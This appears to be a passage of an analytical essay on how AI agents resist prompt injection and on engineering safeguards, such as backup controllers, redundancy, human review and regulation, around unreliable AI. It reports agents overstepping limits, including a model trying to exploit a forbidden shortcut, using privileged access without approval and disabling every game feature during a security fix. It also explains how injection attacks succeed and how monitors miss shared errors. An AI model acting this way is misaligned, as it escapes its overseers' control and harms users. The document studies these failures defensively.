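OpenAI's internal results suggest the same thing. The company trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red to test the finished model. The share of indirect injections that succeeded in that test fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure success differently, but we would expect such a gap if Astra had partly learned to resist GPT-Red's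 particular kinds of attacks.

An agent's resistance to attack also depends on where it works. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarises. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

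If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would give attackers a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, and 25 would give them a 99% chance. The real attackers needed about 200 attempts to reach 79%, so the attempts were far from independent. The model probably resisted repeated attempts in some situations and failed early in others. The average single-attempt rate therefore hides situations in which the model is much easier to fool, and an attacker can choose those.

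Claude Opus 5 has the best result for a browser agent. According to The Decoder, none of the attacks in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios succeeded. This is a big improvement, but 129 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. If they were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true failure rate of about 2% would still be plausible.

### Whether greater ability brings resistance

Newer models are both more capable and harder to fool, but greater ability may not be the reason. OpenAI made Astra more capable and also trained it specifically to resist injections. A better test would make a model more capable without that extra training. Tseng and colleagues did this with Go networks, and the stronger versions lost to the circular adversary more often. System cards don't provide this comparison, because each new model combines new abilities with new safety training.

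Comparing models of similar age gives limited evidence on whether more capable models are more resistant to prompt injection. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against the flagship model, Sol, and 2.94% against the smaller Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result then seen on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that it was broadly level with the older Opus 4.8 across tests of attacks on agents. Although resistance has risen over time, more capable models have not consistently been more resistant.

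There is still a good argument that more capable models will recognise manipulation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. Spotting these tricks takes judgement about what a user would want and whether a request makes sense, and a more capable model should have better judgement.

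One of OpenAI's tests of Astra supports this. The company gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. It repeatedly revised the test to make failure more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

But attackers benefit from better models too. The attacker in AutoDojo was a language model, and Ma and colleagues expect its attacks to improve as such models become more capable. More persuasive attacks may therefore partly offset improvements in a defender's judgement.

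Judgement also can't replace information that an agent doesn't have. Suppose a family's shared to-do list includes booking a table for six on Friday. If a neighbour can edit the list, the agent can't tell from that entry alone whether the family wrote it. A cleverer agent might notice an absurd entry, but it would have no reason to question a plausible one. It could ask the user, though this would be less convenient. Asking may also carry a risk, because Sehwag and colleagues (2026), cited by Ma and colleagues, found that agents became much more susceptible to injection while seeking to clarify an ambiguous request.

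Crude attacks will probably keep failing as models improve, but an attacker's instruction that looks like a plausible entry on a to-do list is a different problem. Defences that track where information came from have an advantage here, because the model cannot tell the source of a text by reading it.

### Mistakes with no attacker

Agents can also do damage when everyone involved means well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays the account of a game developer who asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Afterwards nothing worked, because Astra had turned off every feature, with a note to turn each one back on once the security fixes were done. The product was in a sense more secure, but any human programmer would have known that the developer wanted a working game.

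OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a broader test of such mistakes. The company gave agents tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications. It made the instructions ambiguous, included files or accounts that were easy to confuse, and set up complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The test measured how often an agent did something its user had not authorised or would not have wanted. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask.

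| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble. Astra did far better than the older models. Within the GPT-5.6 family, however, the flagship Sol did worse than Terra, and it also did worse than Luna once all three had the confirmation policy.

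The policy helped the older models most, cutting Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. But it is an instruction, so it works only when the model recognises that it should ask. It barely changed how often Astra leaked data, which was 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it. A payment system that blocks transfers until the user presses a button doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

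An agent's mistake and the access that lets it do damage are separate problems, and developers can work on both. OpenAI did so after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident centered on hard exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI then isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, so that a misbehaving agent could reach less and staff could stop it.

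OpenAI also tested the behaviour directly by planting a forbidden shortcut in the software around some of the hardest exercises. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, Sol seriously tried to break into the shortcut 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In simulations of the company's own coding work, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed.

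The game developer's case also has these two parts. Astra's mistake was to treat switching everything off as an acceptable way to make a product secure. The harm from a mistake like that depends on the agent's access. If the agent can change only a test copy, the developer can discard the copy and try again, but if the agent can change the live game without anyone's approval, every player loses access to the game at once.

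## Safeguards around an unreliable AI component

Engineers can reply to this argument that they have never needed perfect parts. Valves stick and engines fail, but airliners are very safe because their designers assume that any part may fail and provide a backup. On this view, an AI component with blind spots is one more unreliable part. Researchers may never fully fix the Go programs, but a similar weakness in a power station's AI would do little harm if no wrong output from it could cause a disaster by itself.

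This answer is hard to dismiss because it accepts most of the argument. Its supporters can agree that capable systems have blind spots, that nobody knows how to remove them all, and that accidents or adversaries will eventually trigger them. They deny only that the resulting failures must cause serious harm. The dispute is therefore about whether the equipment and people around the AI would still limit the harm when it fails.

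### Limits and a backup controller

One safeguard is to limit what the AI may do. For example, developers restrict a language-model agent to certain tools. Exchanges similarly halt trading for all traders after a sharp price move. In a control system, the limit might apply to how fast something can change. In the earlier example of the 300 grid batteries, the AI's mistake removed 1,500 MW within seconds. If the gateway that passes on the AI's commands let the group's output change by at most 100 MW a minute, losing that much power would take 15 minutes, and the operator could start other power stations in the meantime.

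This limit slows the batteries' response to a sudden shortage, and they are most useful when they respond within seconds. The operator could keep that speed by leaving the emergency response to a fixed rule in each battery's own controller, where the AI can't change it.

A more thorough safeguard, called a simplex architecture, pairs the AI with a much simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches control between them. The AI runs the plant while conditions are safe, and the monitor hands control to the backup before they become unsafe. The backup may be inefficient, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify, by proof or exhaustive testing, how it behaves in every situation it is meant to handle.

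Suppose a learned model decides when to pump water into a tower, so that the pump runs when electricity is cheap. The tower overflows at 8 metres, and the pump can raise the water by at most 5 cm a minute. A monitor reads the level once a minute and, if it has reached 7.85 metres, switches to a backup that stops the pump. The pump can take two minutes to stop, so the water can rise for at most three minutes after it reaches the threshold. This adds at most 15 cm, so the tower will not overflow.

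That conclusion holds whatever the model does, even if it misreads an unusual pattern of demand or an adversary fools it, because the calculation depends only on the tower, the pump and the monitor. Below 7.85 metres the model can still save money, so the utility keeps most of the benefit of using AI.

The calculation assumes that the level sensor is accurate, that nobody has fitted a bigger pump, and that the pump stops on command. An adversary who could alter the sensor reading could defeat the monitor, so the monitor needs its own sensor and should not share a computer with the AI.

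The backup must also take over early enough to keep the system safe. If the town needs at least 3 metres of water for firefighting, the backup can start the pump when the level gets low. But if a heatwave makes people use water faster than the pump can supply it, the level will keep falling. The monitor would have to switch to the backup much earlier, perhaps the night before, which requires a forecast of demand. The simple safeguard would then depend on the kind of prediction that made the AI risky.

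### Failures that the monitor was not designed for

The tower's monitor can catch failures that nobody foresaw, because it checks for the harmful result, whatever the cause. But it misses any harm it doesn't measure. If the model switched the pump on and off every few seconds, the motor might burn out while the water level stayed perfect.

Engineers could add a rule about switching, and another for each other danger they thought of. This works well for a pump, which can fail in relatively few ways, but is harder for a car in city traffic or an agent with access to someone's email. Engineers have no simple way to measure whether an agent has booked the hotel its user would have wanted.

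Another option is to monitor the AI itself and switch away from it when it shows signs of uncertainty. The earlier cases are evidence against relying on this. KataGo and the weather models trained without strong hurricanes gave little or no warning of their worst errors, so such a monitor would have switched too late.

A monitor can also look for inputs unlike the training data. It would probably notice a record temperature, but many unfamiliar situations are new combinations of familiar readings, which are harder to detect. A learned monitor may also have blind spots of its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest in their joint guidance that operators may move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as they gain experience, to catch subtler faults. That is reasonable if operators keep the fixed limits as well, because those are the only part of the arrangement simple enough to verify.

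Cascading failures are especially difficult to guard against. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed to handle statistically describable uncertainty struggles when one failure sets off others and the crisis goes beyond the assumptions behind its training. They conclude that AI in infrastructure should have only bounded autonomy, with people and institutions governing the rest. Fixed monitors have a similar weakness. Each may correctly put its own machine into a safe state, but a hundred machines shutting down together can still cause a blackout. Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets in a similar way when they each stopped safely.

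### Two channels that fail together

Another traditional safeguard is redundancy, in which two or more channels do the same job and the system fails only if all of them fail. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Engineers use redundancy to build very reliable systems from fairly reliable parts.

The calculation changes if some failures have a shared cause, such as a flood that reaches both computers or a mistake in software that both run. Let p be the chance that one channel fails on a given demand, and let β be the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other channel. The chance that both fail is

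βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The results below use p = 1 in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | About once in 91,000 |
| 10% | About once in 10,000 |
| 50% | About once in 2,000 |

If only 10% of failures have a shared cause, the pair is therefore about a hundred times less reliable than the simple calculation suggests. Adding a third channel barely helps if the same causes disable all three. Three independent channels would fail together once in a billion demands, but with 10% shared failures they would still fail together about once in 10,000.

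These figures describe ordinary demands, and an adversary makes them much worse. Suppose an adversary knows an input that both channels misjudge and manages to supply one demand in 1,000. Each of those demands defeats both channels, so the pair's failure rate rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. A single channel would fail about 20 times in 10,000 under the same attack, so the second channel prevents fewer than half of the failures, when it should have made them a thousand times rarer.

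Redundancy still works against an adversary if no input fools both channels at once, which is more likely when the channels work in very different ways. Two neural networks trained on the same records may well share a weakness, as Go programs from separate developers did. This is a good reason to back up a neural network with a simple device such as a float switch, which probably doesn't share its weaknesses, rather than with a second AI.

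### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many organisations would like to use one language model to check another, and might expect models from different companies to fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

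On the smaller leaderboard, run by Stanford, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Almost every pair agreed more often than random choices would have.

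Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. But even after the researchers allowed for those factors, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

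These results apply to a common check, in which an operator runs two models and asks a person to review any case where they disagree. The check misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. On the Stanford leaderboard, it would have missed 60% of the cases where both were wrong, nearly twice the share expected from random guessing. If more accurate models share more of their errors, switching to two better models will reduce the number of mistakes, but the check will miss a larger share of the cases where both are wrong.

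Some of the agreement may be harmless. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right one, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. The study measured how often models agreed when both were wrong, which is a different quantity from β in the redundancy calculation. Its figures come from exam-style questions, so a utility can't use them to estimate how often two control systems would fail together.

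The researchers then used some models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Judges often overrated models from their own company by more. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. An AI monitor for a language-model agent could therefore be most likely to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Choosing a monitor from a different developer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

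In another test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. The researchers then simulated a market of 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. The result shows that applying to 20 firms gives an applicant little variety when the firms' models judge alike, although some of those rejected may have been poorly qualified, and firms should agree about them.

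### People as the fallback

In one way, a person is an ideal second channel, because people and neural networks tend to make different mistakes. A novice can see the danger in some Go positions that KataGo misjudges. People can be part of the safeguard by approving the AI's proposals or by running the plant without it.

Human approval is hard to do well when the AI is nearly always right. Suppose a system makes one serious error in 10,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 50 a day. The operator will see an error about once every 200 working days. Over that time they will approve nearly 10,000 good recommendations, and each one makes checking seem less necessary.

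Psychologists have studied lapses in sustained attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. His volunteers watched a dull display with nothing else to do, so operators in a busy control room may miss more or fewer signals than they did.

Airport security systems keep screeners alert by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A utility could keep its supervisors alert by inserting deliberately bad recommendations among the AI's real ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. This helps because a supervisor who looks only at the AI's display has little basis for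 disagreeing with it.

Supervision also needs time. A person can review a maintenance plan over a morning, but not a command that takes effect in half a second. If an AI must act that fast, a human approval step either makes the AI too slow to be useful or becomes a formality, and a fixed limit on the AI's actions offers better protection.

Running the plant by hand also requires enough people. Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations and 12 crews who can each operate one manually. If the AI fails at one station, a crew can take over with little disruption, but if a shared defect disables the AI at all 60, each crew has five stations to run. A drill at one station would not reveal this shortage, just as small power cuts did not reveal how quickly Waymo's remote staff would fall behind. If manual skills had faded, the company would have fewer than 12 working crews.

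### Deploying in stages

Operators can limit the damage from an unknown blind spot by introducing a system slowly. They might first run it alongside the existing controls without letting it act, then use it at one site, and expand only if it works there. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment built for testing, where quick, rough simulations are enough. More realistic tests follow, including hardware-in-the-loop tests that connect real controllers to a simulated plant. The AI should move to the working plant only after these tests, and testing should continue there.

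A successful trial gives less assurance when a single event could make the system fail at every site. Suppose that 100 sites run a new system for 30 days without a failure. If all 3,000 site-days are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 site-days. But a trigger such as a heatwave would affect every site on the same day, so the trial provides only 30 independent days of evidence about such triggers. With the same confidence, the operator can rule out only triggers that occur more often than about one day in ten. The operator could learn more about them by running the trial through a summer and a winter, but not by adding sites.

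Staging also protects less against an adversary, who can find a weakness during the trial and wait to exploit it until the system is deployed everywhere. A sensible precaution is never to move every site to the same version. If a fifth of the sites keep the older software for some months, a defect in the new version can't disable them. However, the utility has to maintain two versions, and both may share older flaws.

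### What a proof of robustness covers

The proof in the water tower example is about the plant and assumes nothing about the AI. Researchers have also developed ways to prove properties of a neural network itself. The usual guarantee is that, for a particular input x, no altered input x′ within a distance ε of x changes the network's decision.

A simple detector shows how such a proof works. Suppose it takes two sensor readings, a and b, calculates s = 2a − b, and raises an alarm when s is above 0. If a is 3 and b is 4, s is 2 and the alarm sounds. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.5, s could fall by at most 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. It would still be at least 0.5, so the alarm is certain to sound even if an attacker chose the errors. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.7, s could fall by 2.1 to −0.1, and the alarm might not sound.

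A neural network performs many such sums in layers, with a simple step after each. A proof can bound the largest possible error layer by layer, but the bounds usually widen with each layer. For a large network they often become too wide to prove anything, even when the network is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take impractically long.

Unlike testing, a successful proof covers every alteration within ε, including adaptive attacks that nobody has thought of yet. That would end the cycle of attack and repair for this type of attack.

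The guarantee is still narrow. It ensures only that the decision stays the same, even if that decision is wrong, so a fire alarm that never sounds would count as perfectly robust. A proof also usually covers only the inputs that someone checked, not the new ones the system will receive in use.

More importantly, most of the failures in the earlier cases came from large departures from normal conditions, not small alterations. Examples include a legal but very unusual ring of stones in Go, a row of cones on a freeway, and a record heatwave. To cover such cases, a proof would require someone to define mathematically every situation that could matter and the right response to each. Engineers can do that for a water tower, which is why proofs about a simple backup are much more useful than proofs about the AI it backs up.

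### Advice from nine security agencies

The most detailed official advice on these safeguards is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, and it sets out four principles:

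1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task.
3. Establish governance, testing and assurance.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

It is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. It is more tentative about AI in general, which it says "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently. This would allow a learned model to adjust a pump, provided that something else keeps the pump safe.

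Under the second principle, operators should ask whether an established technology would meet their needs before they consider AI. NSA (2025) goes further in its summary of the guidance, advising operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance gives a fictional example in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets beforehand, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Setting targets in advance makes it easier to reject a system that is impressive but doesn't meet them.

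The agencies also want operators to know what they are buying, since some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose AI features and report any sign that the AI can give bad advice. Operators should be able to switch those features off.

The agencies prefer data to flow one way, from the plant to the AI. The AI analyses the plant's readings elsewhere, with no standing connection back into the control network. An attacker who took over the AI could then corrupt its advice but could not use it to reach the valves and breakers. This arrangement suits forecasting and maintenance, but it can't work for an AI that controls equipment directly, because such a system has to send commands to the plant.

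The guidance therefore treats active control separately, advising operators to limit it unless a human is involved and warning that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, operators should add points where a person can step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a separate sensor's.

The agencies also recommend that operators set performance and safety thresholds in advance and return the plant to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. They want emergency plans to explain how to bypass or replace the AI, because adding it creates new ways for the whole system to fail.

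This is close to what a supporter of the engineering view would ask for, and the guidance acknowledges some gaps. It describes whether current methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants as an open question. It also notes that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. It covers shared blind spots in less detail, and an operator could follow all four principles and still install the same model as every neighbouring utility.

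No operator has to follow any of it. The guidance states that it imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary.

### What is binding

A year after the guidance appeared, Pendleton and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that they think voluntary caution is falling behind. They say American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect their systems, and that few guardrails have emerged. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

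They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps run power, water and communications networks, and data centres need all three. If a grid operator's AI runs in a distant data centre, a large power cut could disable the AI and any backup in the same building just when the operator most needs them. The concentration of AI in a few companies adds another shared cause of failure. The authors warned in 2024 about a similar concentration in cloud computing, and several large outages followed.

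Their central recommendation is that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies build in resilience now, using established practice from earlier technologies, while changing course is still affordable. They argue that AI has enough money and momentum behind it to absorb the extra cost. The argument about timing is sound for fallbacks in particular, because keeping a manual system working is cheaper than rebuilding one after its operators have retired. Supporters of rapid adoption might reply that delay has drawbacks too, since AI can also find faults and weaknesses that people miss.

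Like the joint guidance, the Carnegie report is only advice. New York's order to its utilities is binding, but it requires them to disclose their uses of AI and does not prescribe safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include AI safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which their makers may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, avoid over-relying on them, and override or stop them.

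These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for safety components of infrastructure.

The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A system used only to improve efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. An AI that shuts off a gas supply when it detects a leak is clearly covered. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity probably isn't covered if a verified backup keeps the water safe. A system that controls hundreds of grid batteries is harder to classify because its purpose may be to save money, but its failure could cut power to a hospital.

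It is also unclear how anyone will measure compliance. Companies that follow official European standards can presume that they meet the corresponding duties, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated. Until there is a standard for robustness, companies and regulators will have to decide for themselves much of what "as resilient as possible" means.

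The duties apply to a system already in service before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private water company that installs a learned dosing controller in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could run it for decades without having to meet the robustness requirements.
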